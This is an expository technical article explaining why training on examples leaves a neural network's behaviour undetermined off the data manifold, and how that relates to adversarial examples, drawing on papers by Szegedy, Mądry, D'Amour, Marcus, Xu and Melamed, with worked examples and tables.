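# Why fitting a function to examples can miss what a behaviour requires, and the data-manifold explanation of adversarial examples

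## Training on examples, data manifolds and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class. Engineers choose a general form for the function, now almost always a neural network with a very large number of adjustable constants (its parameters). They then run a procedure that adjusts the parameters, rather than setting them by hand, until the function gives the right scores on a collection of labelled examples. This can produce extremely accurate classifiers. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) lists a best accuracy of 99.37% on test pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

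Yet suitably chosen pixel changes, too small to see, will usually make a network of this kind misclassify a picture it had classified correctly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model errs while a person sees no relevant change. One family of explanations holds that real images lie on or near a thin surface (the data manifold) in the space of all possible pixel values, and that training determines what the network does on that surface but not a short distance away from it.

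### Fitting a classifier

Here x is the list of pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and θ is the network's parameters. The network turns x into one score per class. The softmax, a standard last step, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which that answer switches from one class to another.

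Training needs a number that measures how wrong an answer is. This is the loss, L(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label. The usual choice for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label: 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is one half, about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the aim of ordinary training as finding the θ that minimises the risk,

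E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ L(θ, x, y) ],

which is the average loss over pairs of inputs and labels from a probability distribution D. This D is the training distribution. Nobody can compute the average over D itself, so in practice engineers minimise the average over a finite sample.

Training reduces the loss by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Each training step computes this gradient, normally on a small random batch of examples, and moves all the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

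The risk weights every input by its probability, so an input that D never produces adds nothing to the risk, whatever the network does with it. But the intended rule gives the right output on every input in the domain, including unusual ones.

### Turning the gradient on the input

Training changes the parameters θ to lower the loss. An attacker can use the same calculation to raise the loss by changing the pixels x, while keeping θ and the label fixed. The gradient with respect to x shows how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. The simplest attack, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) named the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step. It adds a small fixed amount ε to every pixel value whose increase raises the loss and subtracts ε from the others.

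Projected gradient descent is the stronger version with many steps. (The name comes from descending on the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss.) It works like this:

1. Start from a random point within the permitted distance of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
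3. If the result lies outside the permitted distance, replace it with the nearest point inside. Then go back to step 2, until the loss stops rising.

Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The final losses for each image were close together, without outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. The search could still have missed an isolated point with a higher loss. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated perturbation size. Because a stronger attack may exist, the measured value is only an upper bound on the true figure.

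Two measures of the permitted distance are common. The L2 norm of a perturbation is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single number. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 numbers. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives 8/255 in the L-infinity norm as the most common limit for this collection. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. If all 3,072 values shift by the full amount, the L2 length of the perturbation is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. An attacker with an L2 limit of 1.74 could instead change three values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone, which the L-infinity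 limit forbids. For comparison, two images made of random pixels are about 22.6 apart in L2 distance. Both norms are convenient stand-ins for "no relevant change", but neither measures what people see.

### The surface on which images lie

Each CIFAR-10 photograph is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Pope and colleagues repeat two observations from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and others that make it plausible that real images fill very little of this space. The first is that random pixels nearly always look like static rather than a meaningful picture. The second is that changing a real image's brightness or contrast a little gives another real image close to it, so real images seem to form connected sheets rather than isolated points.

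The manifold hypothesis states that real data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A manifold is a surface, possibly curved, that looks flat from close up, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point can move without leaving it. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) includes an unusually clear example, a set of 698 photographs of a sculpted face. Each photograph has 4,096 pixels, but only three things vary between them, two for the camera's position and one for the light, so the photographs should lie on a three-dimensional surface. Moving along the surface (an on-manifold change) gives another view of the same face, while moving away from it (an off-manifold change) gives a picture that this camera could not have taken. The number of independent directions that lead off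 the surface is called the codimension. It equals the number of input dimensions minus the dimension of the manifold, which is 4,093 here.

Nobody knows which factors, or how many, account for the variation among ordinary photographs, so researchers have to estimate the dimension from the data. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data vary most, then repeatedly finds the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation. The estimated dimension is the number of directions needed to cover most of the variance. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that, for CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions cover 90% of the variance and 216 cover 95%. The method fits only flat surfaces, so it can overestimate the dimension of curved data. *Your diffusion model secretly knows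 the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) tests a probabilistic form of the method on a curve that winds through 100 dimensions, and gets an estimate of 98 when the correct dimension is 1.

Nearest-neighbour estimates cope with curvature, because they look only at small regions. Doubling the radius around a data point doubles the number of other data points inside it if the data lie on a line, quadruples it on a sheet, and multiplies it by 2 to the power d on a surface of d dimensions. The spacing of a point's neighbours therefore gives d away. If T₁, T₂, … Tₖ are the distances from one point to its k nearest neighbours, the estimate at that point is

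d ≈ [ (1/(k−1)) · Σⱼ log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k−1.

When the neighbours are all nearly equally far away, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is high. Pope and colleagues obtained estimates of 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on k, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 numbers per image. They checked the method on artificial images from a generator with ten free inputs, and the estimates settled near ten.

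Ten dimensions is an easy case, though. Stanczuk and colleagues got nearest-neighbour estimates between 34 and 40 for artificial images constructed to have 100 dimensions. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show that this shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises. They also show that the estimates rise in the early layers of networks, even though the layers of nearly all networks provably cannot raise the dimension of the data passing through them. So the estimates can be wrong even about which of two sets of data has more dimensions.

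Stanczuk and colleagues proposed an alternative that estimates the codimension directly. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Close to the manifold, the model's correction to a noisy image points almost straight back to the manifold. They collected many such corrections around one image, counted how many independent directions they spanned, and subtracted that count from the number of input dimensions to estimate the manifold's dimension. On the artificial images with 100 dimensions, the method gave 98 to 100. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it gave more than ten times the nearest-neighbour figure. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), which also used diffusion models, reports a third value.

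| Method | Estimated dimension of MNIST | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 7 to 13 | Pope and colleagues |
| Nearest neighbours | 13 to 14 | Stanczuk and colleagues |
| Principal components, within small regions | 38 | Stanczuk and colleagues |
| Diffusion model | 97 | *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* |
| Diffusion model, highest value for any digit | 152 | Stanczuk and colleagues |
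| Principal components, 95% of variance | 153 | Melamed and colleagues |
| Probabilistic principal components | 706 | Stanczuk and colleagues |

These estimates disagree partly because of error and partly because the question has no single answer. Shrinking the digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 reduced the estimate of 97 to about 30. The estimate was 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, which fits the argument in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) that images lie on several separate surfaces of different dimension, roughly one per class. The answer also depends on the scale at which the data are examined. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a physics text, explains that noisy data around a curve look one-dimensional at large scales, and two-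 and then three-dimensional at smaller scales, where the noise becomes visible.

The true manifold of natural images is unknown, so every experiment that sorts perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold ones uses an approximation, such as the leading principal components or the outputs of a generative model. A finding that a perturbation leaves the manifold directly shows only that it leaves the approximation. Still, the codimension of colour photographs seems to be large. For CIFAR-10, it is 3,046 if the manifold has 26 dimensions and 2,856 if it has 216.

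### The discovery of 2013

Two groups independently showed in 2013 how fragile trained classifiers are, according to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). One group worked in computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) changed an input by following the gradient of the classifier's output, projecting the input back whenever it went beyond a distance limit. They altered a handwritten 3 until the classifier labelled it a 7, though it only weakly resembled one. They also attacked detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Adding five to ten keywords to a malicious file was almost always enough to get it past a linear detector.

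Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by the L2 norm, that would make a network give an image a label they chose. They found a hard-to-see perturbation for every network and image they tried. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is less than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

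They tested a network on MNIST that had an error rate of 1.54% on test digits. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.065 per pixel made it misclassify every digit, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Even noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large as the adversarial perturbations, made it misclassify only 4.3% of digits. The errors therefore depend on the direction of a perturbation, not just its size. They also trained two networks on separate halves of the data. Perturbations made for the first network and scaled up to 0.1 made the second misclassify 43% of digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. This suggests that the vulnerability is not just an accident of one training run or one training sample.

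A network can do well on new images and still have an error next to practically every one of them. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that this is because adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of extremely low probability, so that a test set almost never contains one, even though the pockets are everywhere, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. The analogy is mathematically sound, because a number drawn at random from an interval is rational with probability zero, although there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every point. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of slides from a reading group, points out the consequence for training, which is that a classifier could be wrong on every point in such a set without any effect on its risk.

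But *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that the analogy supplies no mechanism. One can write down a rule that treats rational and irrational numbers oppositely, but the analogy doesn't explain why gradient descent would produce such a rule. Szegedy's group pointed to the high nonlinearity of deep networks without explaining further. Their own transfer result is also hard to reconcile with scattered pockets, since two networks with no training images in common would have to form many of the same pockets. The part of their guess that has lasted is that adversarial examples are improbable under the training distribution.

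### The two claims

Fitting a function to examples constrains it where the training distribution supplies examples and hardly anywhere else, so a network can reach a very low loss without learning the intended rule. Biggio and colleagues noted that minimising risk leaves a classifier's output relatively unconstrained in regions where the data have almost no probability. Goodfellow and colleagues compared trained classifiers to a Potemkin village, because they work on naturally occurring inputs and fail on improbable ones. A large enough network can represent a function that resists attack, as they granted, but training will not necessarily find it.

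The second claim, the manifold explanation, is that adversarial perturbations work because they push an image off the data manifold. In one version, training doesn't change how the model responds to movement in off-manifold directions. In the other, training bends the decision boundary along those directions to separate the classes.

The second claim adds geometry to the first. If the manifold's codimension runs into the thousands, every real image lies right next to a region without examples, and a perturbation too small to see is enough to move the image into it. The first claim does not depend on the second, because a network could follow a substitute for the intended rule on the manifold itself, among ordinary images. Adversarial examples that turned out to lie on the manifold would therefore count against the second claim but not the first.

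## Why a good fit on the training data leaves the behaviour undetermined

Suppose gradient descent has found a network f with the lowest risk anyone could hope for, where the risk R(f) is the average loss over the training distribution. Two networks can both have this low risk and still behave very differently on particular inputs, and the difference need not come from bad luck or poor engineering.

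### What an average leaves open

Inputs that the training distribution never produces add nothing to the risk, so infinitely many functions have the same R(f) but disagree on those inputs. Gradient descent uses only the losses on sampled examples, which provide no signal in favour of any of these functions. A held-out test set doesn't help, because engineers normally draw it from the same distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats a good test score as a contract that covers only aggregate performance on future data from that distribution.

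Even for inputs that the data distribution can produce, a small average loss limits only how often errors occur. A classifier that gets an answer wrong has given the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss on that input is at least 0.69. An average loss of 0.01 therefore allows errors on at most 0.01/0.69, or about 1.4%, of inputs. The average sets no such limit on the worst single input. A loss of 20 means that the network gave the correct label a probability of about two in a billion. If such inputs turn up once in a billion draws, they add only 0.00000002 to the average, but their rarity doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for them instead of drawing inputs at random.

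Universal approximation theorems don't solve this problem. They state that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, some network's output stays within that tolerance at every point of the region, including unsampled points. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998), a critique of the neural-network models that psychologists were using at the time, pointed out that these proofs establish only that some network can approximate the function, not that a particular network with, say, ten hidden units can. The proofs also concern what networks can represent rather than what they can learn. And the theorems apply equally to any continuous function that matches the intended rule on the training examples but departs from it elsewhere, so some network approximates that function just as closely.

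### Copying four binary digits

Marcus's own example is copying a string of binary digits. In his 1998 experiments the strings had ten digits, and a network with ten hidden units easily learned to copy all 1,024 of them. He then trained the same kind of network only on even numbers, the strings that end in 0. Given a string of ones, it returned the string with the last digit changed to 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of layers or the order of the examples made no difference. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) reports the same failure with four digits, which makes the counting easier.

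There are sixteen strings of four binary digits, and eight of them are even. A function that fits the eight even examples must copy those strings, but it can return any of the sixteen possible outputs for each of the eight odd strings. So 16⁸ functions, about 4.3 billion, fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them copies every string.

To see which of these gradient descent finds, look at the weights. The network has four inputs x₁ to x₄, three hidden units and four outputs. Leaving out constant terms, hidden unit j computes

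hⱼ = σ(wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + wⱼ₃x₃ + wⱼ₄x₄),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The gradient of the loss L with respect to one of these weights is

∂L/∂wⱼᵢ = δⱼ · xᵢ,

where δⱼ is the share of the error that the algorithm passes back to hidden unit j. In all eight training examples x₄ is 0. The gradient for every weight leading out of the last input is therefore 0 at every step, and those weights keep the random values they started with.

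The last output has the opposite problem, because training does change its weights, but always in the same direction. It computes o₄ = σ(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃), and its target is 0 in every example. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is

∂L/∂vⱼ = (o₄ − 0) · o₄(1 − o₄) · hⱼ.

Every factor is positive, so each step lowers every weight, and the last output moves towards 0 whatever the input. The formula doesn't include the other three outputs, so even if they have learned to copy perfectly, that doesn't help the last one. Given 1111, the network generally returns 1110.

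Coding the digits as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem. The weights from the last input then change, because their updates are no longer multiplied by zero. But an input that is −1 in every example carries no information, and Marcus found that such networks still learn nothing about how the last input relates to the output. More experience with the digit in another task doesn't help either. Marcus first trained a ten-digit network to copy all the strings, so that the last digit took both values, and then trained it to reverse strings, using only even numbers. It did not extend the reversal to odd numbers.

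Marcus doesn't call the network's answer a mistake. The last digit is never 1 in the training data, and the network extended that regularity in a mathematically sound way. The adults he informally asked continued the copying pattern instead. Both answers fit the data, so the example shows that a network trained by gradient descent can generalise differently from people. This is evidence against the theory Marcus was criticising, that networks of this type explain how people generalise. For an engineer, the difference is a problem only if they wanted the human answer, as they usually do.

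What a network learns from the examples also depends on its architecture. Marcus points out that a network with one input, one weight and one output, where the input level represents the whole number, learns to copy any number from very few examples because it has only one weight to adjust. A network that used the same weights at every digit position, much as convolutional networks use the same weights on every patch of an image, would also get the last digit right. In both cases the architecture supplies what the examples lack, and the designer must already know something about the rule to choose it.

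### Outside the training range

An input that never varies in training is an extreme case. More often, an input varies within some range, and the network later receives values outside it. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into 0. A network of these units is a piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces, so along any ray from the origin its output eventually follows a straight line.

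How soon this happens is the subject of a theorem by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. For a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared loss, and any direction v,

[ f((t + h)v) − f(tv) ] / h → β as t → ∞,

where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The difference from β falls below any given ε at a distance of order 1/ε. The proof assumes an idealised network, infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The fit was nearly perfect (R² above 0.99), and the predictions straightened out almost as soon as they left the data.

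If a network has learned y = x² very accurately between −1 and 1, and continues past x = 1 with its slope at that point, about 2, it will predict about 5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 9. More examples from between −1 and 1 would improve the fit in that range but would not reduce the error at 3. In the experiments, networks similarly failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

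ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions, but only if the training data cover every direction. When Xu and colleagues held one input dimension constant during training, the networks extrapolated even linear functions badly. Copying is a linear function, and the last digit in Marcus's training data was constant, so one would expect his result from theirs. Xu and colleagues suggest that photographs can have the same gap. If camels appear only in deserts, the training data lack some combinations of animal and background, and the condition for correct extrapolation is not met.

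The exceptions resemble Marcus's single-weight network. Networks whose units compute the hyperbolic tangent extrapolate that function well if the training range is wide enough, but they don't extrapolate other functions well. A network with two layers of squaring units extrapolates a quadratic function, while one with four layers does not, because it builds polynomials of higher degree. Networks that operate on graphs can find shortest paths in graphs unlike those they trained on if the designers build the right nonlinear operation into the architecture or the inputs. Xu and colleagues concede that this requires knowledge of the domain or an extensive search.

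All this concerns inputs some distance outside the training range. But an adversarial perturbation moves a photograph only a tiny distance, and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. The theorem is good evidence that a network can fit the data closely without having learned the rule, but we can infer little from it about what a network does just off the data manifold. A different theorem, about directions in which the data never vary, is more relevant there.

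### Equal scores and different networks

If the training data don't determine some behaviour, arbitrary details of the training run should determine it, and networks that differ only in those details should differ in that behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues tested this. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

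D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic. People catch the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for an average of D days. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2. The two settings fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak under the first and about 4.5% under the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent from different starting values of D, the forecast peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The same model had generated the simulated data, so the problem can arise even with a simple model that is exactly right.

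For the main test, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the examples. They measured each copy's accuracy on ordinary test photographs and on heavily corrupted versions of them. They did the same with 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, which had first trained on a much bigger collection of images.

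| Test photographs | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on corrupted ones. The larger network did much better on average, but its copies' scores still varied, and on low-contrast photographs they varied more than the smaller network's.

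The averages do not show how often the models disagree. Two copies of ResNet-50 typically gave different answers to 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, and to about 25% of ordinary photographs of the same classes.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale in a medical system. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, again varying only the random initialisation. The training photographs came from four types of camera. On photographs from a fifth type, absent from the training data, the copies varied more than on the standard test set. Two of the copies had similar calibration (how well stated confidence matches accuracy) on each of the four familiar cameras but markedly different calibration on the fifth. Only 287 photographs came from the fifth camera, so the evidence is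 weaker than for ImageNet, although the difference in variability was statistically significant.

Some failures outside the training data have a different cause. D'Amour and colleagues mention a classifier of skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought cancerous. The marks carried real information about the label, so even the best possible predictor on that training distribution would use them, and we would expect every copy of such a network to have the same defect. If the copies differ, that suggests a better predictor was available with the same risk, and the training procedure had no way to select it.

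### The reply from inductive bias

The number of functions that fit the examples is a poor guide to which one training will produce. If gradient descent picked one of Marcus's 4.3 billion functions at random, his network would have returned 1110 for the input 1111 in about one run in sixteen, but it generally returned 1110. A training method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over the others that fit the same examples. As Marcus insists, every learner has such a bias, including people.

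A model with two weights shows where a bias can come from. Let f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and let the only training example be the input (2, 1) with the target 5. Every pair of weights with 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 5 fits perfectly. The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of the input (2, 1), so gradient descent from (0, 0) moves the weights along that line and stops at (2, 1), the shortest of all the solutions. If the weights start at (0, 5), which already fits, they do not move. The preference for the short solution therefore comes from the algorithm and its starting point, since the loss is zero for every solution.

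For large networks the bias seems remarkably helpful. As engineers enlarge a network, its error on new examples typically falls, rises to a peak near the size at which it can only just fit all the training examples, and then falls again. This is called double descent. The rise matches the old expectation that a function with more parameters than examples would fit the examples and behave wildly in between. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* (2024), by Zack M. Davis, a programmer who writes about AI, explains that the error falls again because a much larger network can also represent simpler functions that fit the same examples. (The title uses a deliberately literal name for deep neural networks.) Davis argues that people should picture deep learning as curve fitting, in which the outputs interpolate the training data, and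 not as training an animal that might turn on its owner. On this view, makers who are surprised by a network should re-examine the data.

By itself, the argument from the average loss also predicts far more errors than classifiers make. A finite training set fixes the outputs only at the training points, and new photographs almost never coincide with those. If missing constraints were enough to produce errors, a classifier would fail on practically every new photograph. Some bias leads classifiers to the right answers on new photographs, and a few small networks have even learned a general algorithm from a fraction of the possible cases. The claim that fitting misses the intended rule therefore requires an explanation of why this bias succeeds on a new photograph of a cat but fails on a training photograph with invisible changes.

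This reply is right about new photographs from the same source, but it gives much weaker reason to expect good behaviour elsewhere. Double descent is a finding about average error on new draws from the training distribution, so it leaves the same things undetermined as R does. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which gradient descent picks the shortest weights that fit, as in the two-weight case. For any such network, they could construct a small shift of the inputs that roughly tripled its error. That shift barely affected a second network with the same risk but different random numbers in its first layer. Preferring small weights helps on ordinary data, but it still left each of these networks vulnerable to shifts in a direction specific to that network.

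Appealing to simplicity also settles little until someone defines "simpler". In Marcus's task, "copy the input" is the simpler rule for a person, but for his network it is simpler to hold the last output at 0. Researchers have proposed several measures of simplicity for deep networks, but none is known to predict in general which function gradient descent will find. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 shared one dataset but still differed on pixelated photographs. Davis's summary of his own picture, "the model is the dataset", can therefore hold at best for inputs that the training data surround, since interpolation needs data on both sides.

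Differences between random seeds cannot fully explain adversarial examples, though. In that simplified network, the weak directions were different for each set of random numbers, but adversarial perturbations often carry over from one network to another, even in Szegedy's experiment with networks that had no training images in common. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Davis compares networks to hastily written programs. One would expect such programs to have bugs in places the tests don't cover, but probably not the same ones. The shared errors suggest a common cause, either in the data or in the kinds of function that gradient descent tends to find. If the cause is gradient descent, then inductive bias contributes to the problem as well as helping to solve it.

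### Squiggles

In 2018 two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, disagreed about whether this problem will go away as methods improve. Yudkowsky was commenting on a summary of Christiano's research programme, and Davis quotes both sides in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Yudkowsky didn't deny that gradient descent could produce human-level thinking, but he doubted that anyone could use it to reproduce such thinking faithfully within a boundary marked out by human-labelled examples. He expected the learned function to contain "weird squiggles" of the kind that adversarial examples reveal. These are special inputs outside the training distribution that look typical by its standards, but on which the function departs from what people meant by the labels.

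He also made a forecast. By the time anyone tries to build artificial general intelligence with machine learning, there will be no competitive form of supervised learning by gradient descent that is free of squiggles a powerful intelligence could find. No realistic amount of additional computing power would remove them. (He added that he would happily see Ian Goodfellow, whose fast gradient sign method had made the attacks easy to run, receive a billion dollars to prove him wrong.)

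Christiano guessed that classifying every perturbed version of a natural image correctly just takes a larger network, and therefore more data, than classifying most images correctly. He thought that with enough of both, adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs perturbed to maximise the loss but keeps their original labels, would probably work. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

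Christiano's guess implies that robust accuracy should keep rising as adversarially trained networks and their training sets grow, and that it should hold up when attacks improve. A plateau well below ordinary accuracy would be evidence against his guess. Yudkowsky's forecast implies that a sufficiently capable search will keep finding failures in every competitive system, even those that had resisted all earlier attacks. The two claims overlap less than the exchange suggests, because Christiano was talking about perturbations of natural images, while Yudkowsky's squiggles may lie anywhere a powerful search can reach. Both men would be right if a network resisted every small perturbation but still contained squiggles farther out.

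Davis, who says he isn't an expert, thought by 2024 that the evidence leaned towards Christiano. He was impressed by an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo adversarially trained image classifiers and then attacked them with fairly large perturbations, up to 30 in L2 distance. For comparison, two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. The perturbations that changed the networks' answers also changed the answers of people who saw the pictures briefly, while random perturbations of the same size had no effect on people. Some of the networks' boundaries therefore seem to be near human ones, at least for this kind of picture and perturbation. The result is a success for Christiano's side, but the experiment doesn't address Yudkowsky's more powerful searches.

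A commenter under Davis's post was not persuaded, and thought that adversarial training only patches symptoms. It requires deciding beforehand which changes an attacker may make, and knowing the right label for every changed input. Small perturbations of a photograph keep the original label, because a cat with slightly different pixels is still a cat. But the commenter had in mind a system that searches for good states of the world, guided by a learned judgement of what is good. Such a search can end up far from any example that people have labelled, where closeness to a labelled example no longer determines the right label. People would have to judge the new cases one by one, which is slow and expensive when training needs very many of them, and their judgements may have squiggles too.

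## Off-manifold directions that training never corrects

A network's weights start as small random numbers, and one version of the manifold explanation traces adversarial examples to them. Gradient descent adjusts the weights only in directions in which the training data vary. In every other direction the weights keep their random starting values, so the output stays sensitive to changes that don't appear in the training data.

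### A linear classifier with 1,000 inputs

Suppose a classifier computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ and outputs the sign of f(x). In the data, the first 100 inputs are always +1 or −1 and the other 900 are always 0. Every weight starts as a random number with mean 0 and variance 1/1000. The gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is proportional to xᵢ, so it is zero for the last 900 weights on every example, as it was for the weights from Marcus's always-zero digit. Training fits the first 100 weights and leaves the other 900 at their random initial values.

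The 900 weights have no effect on the data, because they multiply zeros, so a test set can't reveal them. But suppose f(x) = 1 at some data point and an attacker can change the last 900 inputs. The 900 weights form a vector of length about √(900/1000), or 0.95. Moving the input a distance r directly opposite to that vector lowers the output by 0.95r, so the sign flips at a distance of about 1.05. That is about a tenth of the data point's length, which is √100 = 10. Spread over 900 inputs, the change is about 0.035 each, while the inputs that carry the data have size 1. If training had set the 900 weights to zero, changing the last 900 inputs would have had no effect.

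Random noise of the same length is nearly harmless. In 900 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the weight vector, so the noise typically changes the output by only about 1/30. Szegedy's group found a similar contrast between noise and adversarial perturbations on MNIST.

The number of constant inputs matters too. Suppose the data still use 100 inputs, but the designer adds more constant ones and sets the starting variance to one divided by the total number of inputs.

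| Total inputs | Length of the untrained weights | Distance that flips the sign | Typical change per constant input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.141 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 0.9995 | 1.0005 | 0.003 |

The L2 distance soon levels off near 1, but the change per input keeps shrinking.

The mechanism was described before it was used to explain adversarial examples. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, studied ordinary errors on new data and described a "frozen subspace" of weights in which gradient descent does no learning, so the starting weights have a lasting effect however long training goes on. He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, studied what happens off the data surface and showed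 that a trained linear function keeps exactly its starting slope in directions perpendicular to that surface. This holds for any flat data surface through the origin, even when the directions in which the data are constant are not individual pixels. Every gradient step is a combination of data points and therefore lies in the surface, so the part of the weights perpendicular to it never changes.

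### The same effect in a two-layer network

Melamed and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with ReLU units. Their network is

N(x) = u₁σ(w₁·x) + … + uₘσ(wₘ·x),

and the sign of N(x) is its answer. The symbols are:

- d is the number of inputs and m the number of hidden units.
- σ is the ReLU function. A unit is active at x if wᵢ·x is at least 0.
- wᵢ holds the d weights into hidden unit i. They start as independent random numbers with variance 1/d, and gradient descent trains them.
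- uᵢ is the weight from hidden unit i to the output. It is +1/√m or −1/√m at random, and it stays fixed.
- P is the flat surface that contains all the data. It passes through the origin and has d − ℓ dimensions, so ℓ is its codimension.

The gradient of N with respect to wᵢ is uᵢx if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. Either way it lies in P, so training never changes ŵᵢ, the part of wᵢ perpendicular to P.

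Their Theorem 4.1 concerns the gradient of the output with respect to the input, at any point x₀ on P. If k of the m units are active at x₀, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights, the part of that gradient perpendicular to P has length at least

√(kℓ / 2md).

In the proof, the perpendicular part of the gradient is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over the active units. Since neither the training data nor x₀ has any component off P, the vectors ŵᵢ don't affect training or which units are active at x₀, so they are still independent random vectors. The squared length of their sum is therefore close to kℓ/(md), and very unlikely to be less than half of that. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, a surface of 216 dimensions and half the units active, the lower bound on the length is 0.48.

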